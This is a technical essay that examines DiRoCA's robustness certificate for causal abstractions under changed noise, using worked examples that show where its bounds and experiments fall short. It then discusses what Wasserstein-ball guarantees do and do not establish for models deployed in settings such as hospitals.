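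The smaller ball also needs less data to cover the true distribution. For an ordinary W_1 ball in ten dimensions, the required radius shrinks like N^(−1/10) with the number of samples N. With known equations and independent one-dimensional noise terms, it shrinks like N^(−1/2). At 10,000 samples these factors are 0.40 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The improvement depends on the noise terms staying independent. If a new hospital's sickest patients also receive the highest doses, U1 and U2 rise together, and the ball excludes that environment at any radius.

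## A certificate for causal abstractions under changed noise

DiRoCA, which Felekis and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is a method for learning an abstraction map that stays accurate when the noise changes. It requires the causal graphs of a detailed model and a coarse model, the allowed interventions, and a table that matches each detailed intervention to a coarse one. From data it learns a matrix T, which maps a state x of the detailed model to a state Tx of the coarse model. It trains T against an adversary that picks the worst noise in a pair of W_2 balls, one for each model, and a theorem bounds the abstraction error that this noise can cause. The bound is correct for this adversary, but the adversary doesn't change the noise the way a causal model would.

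### Recovering the noise and shifting it

The noise terms are unobserved, so DiRoCA first estimates them from the data, a step known as abduction. It assumes additive noise, meaning that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own noise term, so subtracting the function's value from the variable leaves the noise. In the drug model with X1 = U1 and X2 = 3·X1 + U2, a patient with dose 0.5 and response 2 has U1 = 0.5 and U2 = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The deterministic part of the patient's state is D = (0, 1.5), and the noise is U = (0.5, 0.5). If the equations are unknown, the method fits them by regression, and any error in the fit ends up in the estimated noise.

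This gives N noise samples for each model. The adversary adds a vector θ_i to the i-th detailed sample and θ′_i to the i-th coarse one. The shifted samples stay in a W_2 ball of radius ε if the mean squared shift is at most ε². If Θ is the matrix whose rows are the shifts, this condition is

‖Θ‖_F ≤ ε√N

where the Frobenius norm ‖Θ‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With 100 samples and ε = 0.1, the budget is 1.

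For each intervention, the method recomputes D with the intervened variable set to its new value and adds the same noise samples back. Row i then has a misalignment z_i = Tx_i − x′_i, the gap between the mapped detailed state and the coarse state. Training solves

min over T of max over shifts of (mean over interventions of Σ_i ‖z_i + Tθ_i − θ′_i‖²)

with budgets r_ℓ = ε_ℓ√N for the detailed model and r_h = ε_h√N for the coarse one. The adversary has to use the same shifts for every intervention, so this is the supremum of the mean error from the previous section. The algorithm runs as follows:

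1. Start with all shifts at zero.
2. Take five gradient steps on T that lower the objective.
3. Take two gradient steps on the shifts that raise it. If the shifts exceed their budget, scale them down until they fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective changes by less than 10⁻⁴ from one round to the next.

A second variant assumes that the noise is Gaussian and moves its parameters instead of its samples. The W_2 distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula in terms of their means and covariances. For other distributions the same formula is in general only a lower bound, the Gelbrich bound, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains. When the noise terms are independent, the ball becomes

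‖μ − μ̂‖² + Σ_j (σ_j − σ̂_j)² ≤ ε²

where μ̂ and σ̂_j are the estimated means and standard deviations. At radius 0.1, a noise term with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 can move to mean 0.1, to standard deviation 1.1, or to mean 0.06 and standard deviation 1.08. This variant keeps the noise terms independent, whereas shifts of individual samples can make them rise and fall together.

One term of the Gaussian objective is not smooth, so the adversary uses a simpler surrogate. The formula for it in the appendix seems to be missing a factor of 2. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and with standard deviations a and b, the squared Wasserstein distance is (a − b)². The printed surrogate gives a² + b² − ab, which is 1 instead of 0 when a = b = 1.

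### The bound and a small case

The theorem follows from the triangle inequality. Write Z for the matrix of misalignments under one intervention, and ‖T‖ for the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Then

√( Σ_i ‖z_i + Tθ_i − θ′_i‖² ) ≤ ‖Z‖_F + √( Σ_i ‖Tθ_i‖² ) + √( Σ_i ‖θ′_i‖² ) ≤ ‖Z‖_F + r_ℓ‖T‖ + r_h

Squaring this and averaging over interventions gives

worst-case error ≤ mean over interventions of (r_h + ‖Z‖_F + r_ℓ‖T‖)²

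Every term on the right-hand side is easy to compute once T is known. Dividing by N converts the budgets back to radii, and the bound per sample is the mean of (ε_h + m + ε_ℓ‖T‖)², where m is the root-mean-square misalignment.

For the patients on two drugs, a coarse model that records only the total dose has T = (1, 1), so ‖T‖ = √2. Suppose the coarse total is 0.5 too low for every patient and both radii are 0.1. The error is 0.25 before any shift, and the bound is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.141)² = 0.550. The adversary can reach the bound by raising each dose by 0.071 and lowering the coarse total by 0.1, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.741.

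With several coarse variables, the bound can be loose even for one intervention. Suppose T doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while the misalignment is 1 for every patient and lies entirely in the second coordinate. With ε_ℓ = 0.5 and ε_h = 0, the bound is (1 + 2·0.5)² = 4. The adversary can reach at most 2.33, because the direction that T stretches most is not the one where the models disagree. A lemma in the appendix states that the bound equals the maximum, but its proof shows only that the maximum is no larger than the bound. The theorem still holds because it needs only this inequality.

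Averaging over interventions loosens the bound further, because the bound lets the adversary choose a different set of shifts for each intervention. If the two-drug example includes a second, equally weighted intervention under which the coarse total is 0.5 too high, any shift that widens one gap narrows the other. The true worst case then drops to 0.25 + 0.241² = 0.308, while the bound stays at 0.550.

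Gradient ascent fails on the same example. At zero shifts, the two interventions contribute equal and opposite terms to the gradient, so the gradient is zero and the algorithm's adversary never moves.

| Quantity | Error per patient |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from zero | 0.250 |
| True worst case | 0.308 |
| Closed-form bound | 0.550 |

Exact cancellation is a special case, but the order of the three numbers is general, because gradient ascent is an attack and gives a lower bound on the worst case, while the closed form is a certificate and gives an upper bound. Felekis and colleagues describe the min-max problem as convex and tractable, but they prove convexity only for the minimization over T. The adversary maximizes a convex function, which can have several local peaks, so gradient ascent can stop below the worst case even when the gradient doesn't vanish at the start.

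### Distributions that no shift produces

Any W_2 ball with a positive radius contains continuous distributions as well as shifted samples, since the adversary can spread each sample into a small cloud. Felekis and colleagues write that every distribution in the ball is a shifted sample, citing *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but that work proves the weaker result that shifted samples form a smaller set inside the ball. The worst case over them is therefore a lower bound on the worst case over the whole ball. The two are equal if the loss is concave, but squared error is convex.

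For squared error over a single ball, the restriction does not change the worst-case error, provided the noise can take any value. Maximizing a quadratic under one quadratic constraint gives the same optimal value as the dual problem, and the dual here is the formula from the duality theorem. The stretch that reached 1.44 in the earlier worked example was a shift of this kind.

Error rates are different because moving only whole points can understate the worst case. In the classifier example with 100 points, moving whole points gives an error rate of 44%, but reaching the true worst case of 44.4% requires splitting one point. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* addresses this by replacing each sample with K equally weighted copies that can move separately. For losses that grow at most linearly, the result rises to the true worst case as K grows. In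 this example, ten copies of each point are enough to reach 44.4%.

The closed-form bound covers the rest of the ball without any repair, as long as we measure the abstraction error by squared W_2 distance. Let P and P′ be the distributions of detailed and coarse states under one intervention, and let Q and Q′ be any distributions within ε_ℓ and ε_h of them. Write TP for the pushforward of P through T. Since W_2 obeys the triangle inequality,

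W_2(TQ, Q′) ≤ W_2(TQ, TP) + W_2(TP, P′) + W_2(P′, Q′) ≤ ε_ℓ‖T‖ + W_2(TP, P′) + ε_h

The last step holds because a map with Lipschitz constant ‖T‖ stretches W_2 distances by at most a factor of ‖T‖. Q can be continuous or split into any number of pieces. The middle term is at most m because matching row i with row i is one possible coupling. The published bound follows.

This derivation also suggests a tighter certificate for a finished map, with W_2(TP, P′) in place of m. Computing this distance between two samples requires solving a linear program, which a user would need to do only once per intervention. Training with this distance would require solving the program at every step, which is one reason Felekis and colleagues give for comparing fixed rows.

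### What the pairing of rows assumes

Comparing row i of one environment with row i of the other makes sense if both rows describe the same patient. According to the appendix, they do, because abduction gives each row its own noise terms in both models. But the theory elsewhere in the paper treats the two environments as independent samples, in which case rows with the same index are unrelated.

Training on pairs of unrelated rows can produce the wrong map. Suppose each model has a single variable equal to its noise, and the two noise terms are independent standard Gaussians. The right map multiplies by 1, because the two distributions are identical. But a map that multiplies by t has a mean paired error of t² + 1, which is smallest at t = 0, so training would shrink the multiplier to 0. Interventions that shift the means bring the error-minimizing t closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

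The certificate survives a bad pairing but becomes loose. At t = 1 the paired error is 2, while the W_2 distance is zero.

How much this matters depends on the data. In one experiment below, a network computes the coarse state, a code, from the detailed state, an image, so each code corresponds to a particular image. In another, the two samples come from battery experiments at different laboratories, and no row of one corresponds to any row of the other.

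### Shifts that do not propagate

In the drug model, a shift of 1 in U1 raises the dose by 1 and the response by 3, so the state moves by √10, or about 3.16. DiRoCA's general algorithm computes the deterministic part before the adversary perturbs the noise and then holds it fixed, so the same shift raises the dose by 1 but not the response, and the state moves by only 1. One passage in the appendix describes the perturbed noise as passing through the fitted equations, but both the objective and the pseudocode add it afterwards.

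The ball therefore surrounds the observed variables, and the adversary acts more like a faulty dose meter than like doctors who prescribe more freely. This is a serious gap in a certificate about changed noise. Suppose the coarse model keeps only the response, so T = (0, 1), and its response is 0.5 too low for every patient. With ε_ℓ = 0.1 and ε_h = 0, the theorem's bound is (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36. Raising U1 by 0.095 and U2 by 0.032 for every patient moves the noise by 0.1, but it raises the response by 3·0.095 + 0.032 ≈ 0.316. The error becomes 0.816² ≈ 0.67, almost twice the bound.

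For linear models the repair is short. Let M and M′ be the matrices that carry the noise of each model to its variables under a given intervention. The same triangle inequality gives

error ≤ (ε_h‖M′‖ + m + ε_ℓ‖TM‖)²

In the example, TM = (3, 1) has norm √10, and the bound is 0.67, which equals the exact worst case. Under do(X1 = 2), the dose no longer depends on U1, so TM = (0, 1) and the bound returns to 0.36. For nonlinear equations, Lipschitz constants of the maps from noise to states can replace the matrices, though as usual these constants may be far too large.

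Felekis and colleagues have a version of the algorithm for linear models that multiplies the shifted noise by these matrices, so the adversary's shifts propagate correctly. But the theorem covers only the general algorithm and omits the matrices. The omission is harmless when the shifted variable has no effects of its own, as with the pixels of an image at the end of a causal chain.

Fixed noise samples cause two smaller problems in training. For the patient above, do(X1 = 2) gives D = (2, 6). Adding the old noise (0.5, 0.5) puts the dose at 2.5, although the intervention should hold it at 2. The appendix sets the noise of an intervened variable to zero when it recovers noise from interventional data, but the training formula adds the full observational noise back.

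In a longer chain X → Y → Z, an intervention on X creates a mismatch between Y and Z. The appendix's example computes the deterministic part of Z from the values of Y in the interventional data. Training then adds observational noise to both variables, so the value of Y in a training row is no longer the one used to compute Z in that row. A map that depends on how Y and Z vary together would be fitted to the wrong relationship.

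### How the experiments test robustness

The experiments use simulated patients, real battery data and coloured digits. They compare DiRoCA with the same method at radius zero, which ignores changes in the noise, with a method that first averages the interventional distributions, and with two versions of Abs-LiNGAM, which fits the map by least squares to observational data. The tables report measured errors but not the value of the bound, so they give little evidence of how tight the certificate is in practice.

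To simulate a shift, Felekis and colleagues take test data X, make a noisy copy X + N in which N is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and mix the two:

(1 − α)·X + α·(X + N) = X + αN

They call α the fraction of outliers and the procedure Huber contamination. Huber contamination corrupts a fraction α of the samples and leaves the rest clean, but their formula adds noise scaled by α to every sample. With α = 0.1 and σ = 10, every measurement receives noise with standard deviation 1, so the mean squared noise is 1. Corrupting a tenth of the samples at full strength would make it 10. The curves of error against outlier fraction therefore show how error changes as the noise on every sample gets stronger. The two procedures coincide at α = 1, so the results at full corruption are unaffected.

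The paper adds noise directly to the observed variables. It justifies this as a proxy for changing the noise terms, because additive shifts in the noise propagate additively to the variables. That argument fails in the drug model. Adding N1 to the recorded dose and N2 to the response changes the implied U2 by N2 − 3·N1, so the two noise terms become correlated, which the model rules out. The dose would also no longer be fixed under do(X1 = 2).

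None of the tests searches for the worst case, and random noise raises the error much less. In the two-drug example with one intervention, random shifts with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 in each model raise the error to only 0.27 on average, compared with 0.55 under the adversary.

Random noise also favours small maps. If both models receive independent noise with variance σ² and the coarse model has h variables, the expected squared error per row rises by

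σ²·(‖T‖_F² + h)

Only the first term depends on the method, so a map with smaller entries is affected less. DiRoCA's bound penalizes the size of T through r_ℓ‖T‖, and training against shifts also favors a smaller T. An ordinary ridge penalty would also shrink T, without any causal model or adversary. The comparison has no ridge baseline, so part of DiRoCA's advantage may come simply from shrinking T.

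The noise is often far too strong for the certificate to apply. By the Gelbrich bound, adding noise with σ = 10 to a variable with standard deviation 1 moves its distribution by at least √101 − 1 ≈ 9.05 in W_2, but the largest radius in the simulated and battery experiments is 8.

### Results on batteries and coloured digits

The battery data relate the comma gap, a setting of the machine that coats electrodes, to the mass of the coating. The detailed model has two mass measurements, taken at different places, and the coarse model has one. For the coloured digits, the detailed state is an image with 3,072 pixel values and the coarse state is a code of 64 numbers from a pretrained encoder. The digit and its colour are strongly correlated in the observational data, and ten interventions break this correlation. The table gives errors at full corruption, with σ = 10 for the batteries and 0.5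 for the digits. The "theoretical radius" comes from a statistical formula based on the sample size.

| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| DiRoCA, theoretical radius | 297.2 ± 167.8 | 215.0 ± 8.5 |
| DiRoCA, best radius | 268.4 ± 141.8 | 48.2 ± 0.6 |
| Same method, radius zero | 320.2 ± 148.2 | 22,200.7 ± 1,492.7 |
| Best other baseline | 357.4 ± 144.9 | 470.7 ± 8.5 |

The battery result is weak. DiRoCA's lead over radius zero is 23 points, with standard deviations around 150. The main table marks DiRoCA's results as significant, and a paired test can detect a difference despite such a spread, but the appendix gives reason for doubt. The runs at radii 4 and 8 had identical error on clean data (91.76 ± 27.09), so they probably produced the same map, yet their errors under corruption were 321.4 and 307.9. Random test noise alone can apparently produce a gap of 13 points.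 On clean battery data, one version of Abs-LiNGAM had the lowest error, 58.9 against 84.0 for DiRoCA at the theoretical radius.

The gains on the digits are large and well beyond statistical noise, but their source is less clear. The appendix gives the same results as percentage errors, apparently relative to the size of the codes. On that scale, a map that always outputs zero would have an error of about 100%. Under corruption, every baseline did worse than this, and so did DiRoCA at the theoretical radius.

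That radius, 61.69, is hard to interpret for these images. With pixel values between −1 and 1, no image has a norm above √3072 ≈ 55.4, so the adversary can turn every training image uniform grey. The test noise moves an image by about 27.7, well inside the ball. A map that always outputs zero has an error of about 100% however the pixels change, so the best robust map should have a worst-case error no higher than that. An error of 215% inside the ball suggests that training didn't come close to the best robust map.

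Even on clean images, the error fell from 87.6% at radius zero to 20.1% at radius 20, the best radius tried. This suggests that the improvement comes from regularization, since the map has almost 200,000 entries and fits the training noise without a penalty.

The same pattern appears when the test images are rotated by 30 degrees, a change that training never simulates. DiRoCA's error was 28.0% at radius 20 and 101.7% at the theoretical radius, compared with 276.7% for the best baseline. The evaluation first corrects each method's average output using the true codes of the test images, which a deployed system would not have. After this correction, a constant output scores at most 100%.

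### Simulated patients and the choice of radius

LiLUCAS is a linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis with six detailed variables, such as smoking and coughing, and three coarse ones. The version without a Gaussian assumption produced these errors, with σ = 10 at full corruption:

| Radii (detailed, coarse) | Clean data | Full corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 309.8 | 1,290.7 |
| 0.10, 0.03 (theoretical) | 470.1 | 2,928.4 |
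| 1, 1 | 333.0 | 1,385.4 |
| 2, 2 | 315.2 | 1,102.8 |
| 4, 4 | 311.2 | 981.6 |
| 8, 8 | 311.4 | 987.5 |

Here, a well-chosen radius cuts the error under corruption by about a quarter, with almost no increase in error on clean data. The theoretical radius more than doubles the error. It is odd that such small radii increase the error so much, because they should barely change the training problem. Any increase in error from robustness should also grow with the radius, yet the clean error jumps at 0.10 and then falls again. The most likely cause is the optimization.

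The last two rows are suspicious too. The true worst case always grows with the radius, since the maximum of a convex function lies at the edge of the allowed set. If training at radius 8 gives almost the same map as at radius 4, the adversary probably never used the full radius of 4. Its lower estimate of the worst case would then be poor.

Felekis and colleagues also tested what happens when the table that matches interventions contains mistakes. On LiLUCAS, the theoretical radius again gave a larger error than the non-robust method, 459.1 ± 2.8 against 305.5 ± 1.3. The best radius, 4, hardly improved on the non-robust method, with an error of 304.1 ± 7.8. But the test seems to show little about robustness to such mistakes, because the non-robust method's error was slightly higher with the correct table, at 309.8. The correct table already contains strange entries, such as one that matches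 an intervention forcing lung cancer to be present in a non-smoker with a coarse intervention forcing it to be absent.

DiRoCA's best case among the simulated patients is nLUCAS, a nonlinear version of the simulation. At full corruption, the error was 121.6 at radius 4 and 877.5 at radius zero. DiRoCA also had the lower error on clean data when the test used fresh noise samples, with 8.98 against 16.39 for radius zero. When the test reused the training noise, radius zero had the lower error, with 2.42 against 13.48 for DiRoCA.

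The paper's explanation is that the non-robust map overfits the noise samples it was trained on. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the problem with paired rows. If fresh samples break the match between detailed and coarse rows, every map's noise adds to the paired error, so smaller maps score better. Comparing the distributions by W_2 distance instead of row by row would distinguish the two explanations.

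## What a certificate guarantees about noise in a deployed model

Suppose a hospital corrects DiRoCA's bound so that shifts in the noise pass through the equations, and obtains a certificate of 0.67 at radius 0.1. To get from this number to a safe deployment, the hospital needs five premises:

1. After release, the distribution of the noise lies inside the ball.
2. The distance that defines the ball matches real changes, so that plausible changes are short moves.
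3. The causal equations are correct, and subtracting them from the data gives the true noise.
4. The certified loss measures the harm that matters.
5. A low average loss protects individual patients.

The certificate supports none of these premises. It proves only that if a distribution is in the ball, its mean loss is at most the bound. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) places the same condition on its decision rules, which are protected whenever the true test distribution is in the ball. A certificate on pixels doesn't need causal equations, but the other four premises still apply to it.

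### Sampling error and real change

Felekis and colleagues derive a radius from a concentration theorem. It assumes that the noise samples are independent and light-tailed, which means that exp(‖u‖^α) has a finite mean for some α > 0, where u is the vector of noise terms. With d noise terms and a large enough number of samples N, the radius is

ε_d = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂·N) )^min(1/d, 1/2)

where η is the accepted probability of failure, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown environment. Each of the two causal models gets its own radius. The ball of radius √(ε_ℓ² + ε_h²) around the joint empirical environment then contains the true one with probability at least (1 − η_ℓ)(1 − η_h), which is 90.25% if both failure probabilities are 5%.

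The "true" environment is the one that generated the training data. The theorem therefore deals with sampling error, and its radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The shift caused by new doctors or scanners doesn't shrink as the training sample grows. If the model has few variables, a hospital that used the theorem's radius with a huge data set would get a tiny ball and almost no protection against changes in next year's data.

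In high dimensions the radius barely shrinks at all. For d above 2 it falls like N^(−1/d). The coloured digits have 3,072 pixel values, so with 10,000 images the factor is

10,000^(−1/3,072) = exp(−9.21/3,072) ≈ 0.997

Ten times as many images would lower it to 0.996, and halving it would take 2^3,072 images, a number with 925 digits. The very large radius prescribed for the digit images is consistent with this slow decrease.

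For one to three noise terms, the theorem's radius can shrink too quickly as the sample size N grows. Suppose a single noise term is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10,000 samples, the share of ones typically differs from one half by 0.005. Moving that much mass a distance of 1 gives a W_2 distance of √0.005 ≈ 0.07. This distance shrinks like N^(−1/4), while the theorem's radius shrinks like N^(−1/2), so with enough data the ball will usually exclude the true environment. For smooth noise in one dimension, the distance can also shrink like N^(−1/2).

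### Guarantees that escape the dimension

Covering a distribution in high dimensions is hard because the sample must come close to every place where the distribution has mass. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that the slow rate is essentially the best possible for coverage, but that bounding the loss does not require coverage.

A Wasserstein ball can give a valid bound on the true mean loss even when it is far too small to contain the true distribution. For example, let z have 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let the loss be w·z, and draw 10,000 samples. A new draw is about 75 away from the nearest sample, so the W_1 distance between the true and empirical distributions is at least about 75. But the sample mean of the loss typically differs from the true mean by about ‖w‖/100, and the worst distribution in a W_1 ball of radius r around the empirical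 distribution has a mean loss r‖w‖ above the sample mean. For a fixed w, a radius of 0.02 therefore bounds the true mean loss with 97.7% probability. For the bound to hold for every w at once, the radius must be at least the size of the error in the sample mean of z, which is about √(3,072/10,000) ≈ 0.55.

Gao (2023), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a result of this kind for general losses and orders p from 1 to 2. Under conditions on the data distribution, if the radius is of order 1/√n, the robust loss on a sample of n points bounds the true loss from above for all parameter settings at once, up to a residual of order 1/n and logarithmic factors. The proof works because the steepness of the loss controls both the sampling error of its mean and how much it can rise within a ball. The guarantee applies to new data from the same distribution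 as the sample.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the residual and leave room for a shift. With high probability, the robust loss at radius ρ bounds the expected loss under every Q with

W_2²(P, Q) ≤ ρ·(ρ − ρ_n)

where P is the true training distribution and ρ_n is of order 1/√n. If ρ = 0.1 and ρ_n = 0.02, the bound covers shifts of up to √0.008 ≈ 0.089, so sampling error uses up about a tenth of the radius. This is the most useful form for deployment, but the user still has to know that the shift is no larger than 0.089.

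The radius ρ also has an upper limit. Azizian and colleagues' theorem requires it to stay below about half of a critical radius, at which the adversary can move all the mass to the worst possible points for at least one loss in the class. The theorem also requires twice-differentiable losses, which excludes ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops that requirement and covers ReLU networks on bounded data.

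However, their constants are large. Suppose the loss is at most 1, and the critical radius and a constant describing the ball's shape both equal 1. At 95% confidence, the theorem then requires about 700,000 samples for a single loss function, and more for a flexible model. With a million samples, the smallest radius it allows is about 0.2, in units of transport cost.

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) shows that, for a fixed radius, the best robust loss on the sample is close to that on the population. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 samples, the population value exceeds the sample value by more than a complexity term plus 0.02 with probability at most e^(−8), or about 0.03%. The result also covers attacks that may exceed the radius but incur a penalty when they do. It does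 not bound how far the deployed data are from the training data.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that the best achievable adversarial risk on a sample of n points fluctuates like a normal variable around its own average, with a spread of order 1/√n. That average may differ from the true risk, so they first add noise to the data to get a result centred on a true risk. Their bound on how much worse the learned classifier is than the best one does depend on the data's dimension d, because they let the classifier be any function. This bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), or like n^(−1/k) for bounded data with a lower intrinsic dimension, where k is slightly above that dimension. With k = 20 and 10,000 samples, n^(−1/k) is 0.63.

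A physical tolerance can sometimes establish a bound that statistics cannot. If a manufacturer guarantees that a scanner's error never exceeds 0.001 per pixel, a scan with 3,072 pixels can move by at most 0.001·√3,072 ≈ 0.055 in Euclidean distance, so scanner noise lies in a W_∞ ball of that radius. No such guarantee limits a change in the patients.

### Outliers and heavy tails

A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the deployment distribution may also contain much worse distributions. Suppose a fault turns 1% of scans into static, which moves each of them by 50. The W_2 distance is √0.01·50 = 5. A ball of that radius also lets the adversary move every scan by 5, so the certificate will probably be vacuous. Under W_1 the distance is 0.5, which is easier to certify but still lets the adversary move every scan by 0.5.

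If the training data already contain some faulty scans, a rise in their share only changes proportions, which f-divergences handle better. Birrell and Shen also study a divergence that allows both reweighting and transport:

D(Q, P) = inf over R of { f-divergence of R from P + transport cost from R to Q }

The adversary first reweights the data to get R and then moves the points. A proof for classification shows that, for this combined ball too, the best robust loss on the sample is close to the best robust loss on the population.

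If the true distribution has heavy enough tails, no W_2 ball around the data contains it. A Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for example, has infinite variance, so its W_2 distance from any finite sample is infinite. The light-tail condition excludes this case. It also excludes lognormal noise, which is common in medical measurements, because exp(‖u‖^α) has an infinite mean for every α > 0 when u is lognormal. Kim and Kwon's bound for classifiers requires only a finite third moment, so it covers lognormal data, but the probability of a large error then falls as a power of the sample size instead of exponentially.

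The extra distributions in the Wasserstein ball make a certificate loose but not false, as with the unreachable features discussed earlier. This is the best reply to complaints about the ball's shape.

### Hidden causes and wrong equations

An error in the causal equations does more damage than a badly shaped ball, because the certificate can then be false. Suppose severity H, which nobody records, raises the dose and worsens the response:

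X1 = H + V

X2 = 3·X1 − 4·H + U2

Let H, V and U2 be independent Gaussians with mean 0, where H and V have variance ½ and U2 has variance 1. Regressing the response X2 on the dose X1 gives a slope of 3 − 4·½ = 1, although each unit of dose raises the response by 3. The noise computed from the fitted equation is X2 − X1 = 2V − 2H + U2. This noise has zero covariance with the dose, and because all the variables are Gaussian, it is also independent of the dose, so a test of the independence assumption would not reveal that the slope is wrong.

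If a trial sets the dose to 2, the fitted model predicts a mean response of 2, while the true mean is 6. More data won't correct this error, because the estimated slope converges to 1. Felekis and colleagues say that errors in estimated coefficients vanish as the sample grows, which is true only if the equations have the right form and no hidden cause exists. Their assumption of independent noise terms rules out H, but no one can confirm that assumption from the observed data.

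They also argue that robust training can absorb errors in the equations by treating them as shifts in the noise. This works if the error has a known bound. Let Δ be the largest W_2 distance between the true and fitted states of the detailed model under any allowed intervention. By the triangle inequality, adding Δ·‖T‖ inside the square of the corrected bound makes it valid again. In this example, the distance at dose 2 is about 4.1, so Δ would be far larger than a radius of 0.1. Estimating Δ requires interventional data, such as a trial that assigns doses at random.

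Noise that is not additive causes a similar error. Suppose patients differ in their sensitivity to the drug, so that the response to a dose X1 is X2 = (3 + U2)·X1, where X1 and U2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An additive model finds the right slope of 3 and computes the noise as U2·X1, which has standard deviation 1. If someone sets the dose to 10, the response has a standard deviation of 10, but the additive model still predicts 1. The two distributions are at least 9 apart in W_2.

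### Dependent noise

An unrestricted W_2 ball does cover some dependence between noise terms. If U1 and U2 are standard Gaussians, giving them a correlation of c moves their joint distribution by

√( (√(1+c) − 1)² + (√(1−c) − 1)² )

A ball of radius 0.1 around independent noise includes noise with correlations of up to about 0.14, while a correlation of 0.5 needs a radius of 0.37. The Gaussian variant of DiRoCA does not cover correlated noise at any radius.

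Dependence between samples reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, 100 from each of 100 patients, and scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of an average is then 1 + 99·0.5 = 50.5 times as large as with independent scans, so the average is only as precise as one from about 198 independent scans. A Wasserstein radius calculated for 10,000 independent samples will be too small.

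### Noisy measurements of the data

The recorded data may contain measurement noise. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (Hsieh and Gan, 2025) points out that more samples then bring the empirical distribution closer to the corrupted distribution rather than the true one. For example, if a Gaussian variable has variance 1 and the instrument adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.44, the recorded values have standard deviation 1.2. As the hospital records more patients, the W_2 distance between the centre of the ball and the true distribution approaches 0.2 rather than 0.

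One remedy is to enlarge the radius, but this may admit many irrelevant distributions. Hsieh and Gan instead put the ball around the noisy data and keep every clean distribution that would be inside it after the instrument adds its noise. In the example, if we ignore sampling error, this set includes the clean distribution with variance 1 even at radius zero.

For decisions that maximize a concave utility, optimizing against the clean distributions whose noisy versions lie in the Wasserstein ball is less pessimistic than treating the noisy data as clean. By Jensen's inequality, noise with mean zero lowers expected concave utility, so each of these clean distributions gives at least as much expected utility as its noisy version. The method requires the noise distribution to be known exactly, which is realistic when an organisation adds the noise itself to protect privacy, but less so when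 the noise comes from an ageing sensor.

### Harm to individual patients

Even a correct bound may be on the wrong loss. In the earlier example, the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy made far more errors. DiRoCA certifies a squared gap between two models rather than a medical outcome, but a doctor can still use the result. A bound of 0.67 means that the coarse model's mean response is within √0.67 ≈ 0.82 of the detailed model's, which is close enough if the doctor can tolerate an error of 1 in the mean.

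A certificate that bounds the mean loss still allows a model to fail on every member of a rare group. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed tumour and 0 otherwise, and the certificate limits the mean loss to 0.01. The bound then permits 100 missed tumours among 10,000 patients. If exactly 100 of those patients have a rare implant, the model could miss the tumour in every one of them. As with rare interventions, the limit on a group's mean loss is the overall bound divided by the group's share of patients.

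The hospital can certify the group separately, but the certificate needs a larger radius, because the adversary can concentrate the whole allowed perturbation on that group. If the group makes up 1% of the data and the overall W_2 radius is 0.1, the group's radius is 0.1/√0.01 = 1. A certificate at that radius would protect the group, if the bound isn't vacuous there.

A certificate can also bound a quantile instead of a mean. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to find a threshold that new cases stay below with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that if the test distribution is within W_∞ distance s of the held-out distribution, adding s to the threshold preserves the guarantee. For example, if 95% of tumour measurement errors are below 2 mm and the errors can shift by at most 0.3 mm,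 at least 95% of the new errors are below 2.3 mm.

A W_2 ball gives a weaker version of the guarantee. Within radius r, at most a fraction (r/s)² of the probability mass can move further than s. With r = 0.1 mm and s = 0.5 mm, this fraction is 4%, so at least 91% of the errors stay below 2.5 mm. The guarantee does not identify which patients are in the remaining 9%.

A pointwise certificate does apply to a single scan. It guarantees that no change of size up to r can alter the classifier's prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

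### What follows when the premises hold

If the noise lies in the ball, the equations are right and the calculation is a true upper bound, several useful conclusions follow:

- The mean loss is at most the certificate, whatever caused the change. Nobody has to specify how likely each change is.
- The share of cases with a nonnegative loss of t or more is at most the certificate divided by t.
- A deployment that alternates between several environments in the ball has the same protection, because any mixture of distributions in a Wasserstein ball also belongs to it.
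- If the bound holds for all parameter settings at once, the hospital may choose among models on the same data without losing the guarantee.

Unlike an empirical stress test, a certificate provides a guarantee for every change within the Wasserstein ball, even if the change resembles neither an attack nor the random noise in a test set.

### Choosing and monitoring the radius

In simple cases, the radius has a concrete meaning. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that for a continuous outcome in a W_1 ball, the largest possible shift in the mean equals the radius. If the outcome is blood pressure, a radius of 3 mmHg means the average can shift by up to 3 mmHg in either direction, and a clinician can judge whether a larger shift is plausible.

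Past shifts offer better evidence. The hospital can compute the distance between each year's data and the next and use the largest as the radius. If the next shift is comparable to the K earlier ones, it exceeds them all with probability at most 1/(K + 1). A 95% guarantee therefore requires 19 past shifts. With only four, the chance that the next shift exceeds the radius may be as high as 20%. The bound doesn't apply if the next shift comes from a new kind of scanner, because that shift isn't comparable to the earlier ones.

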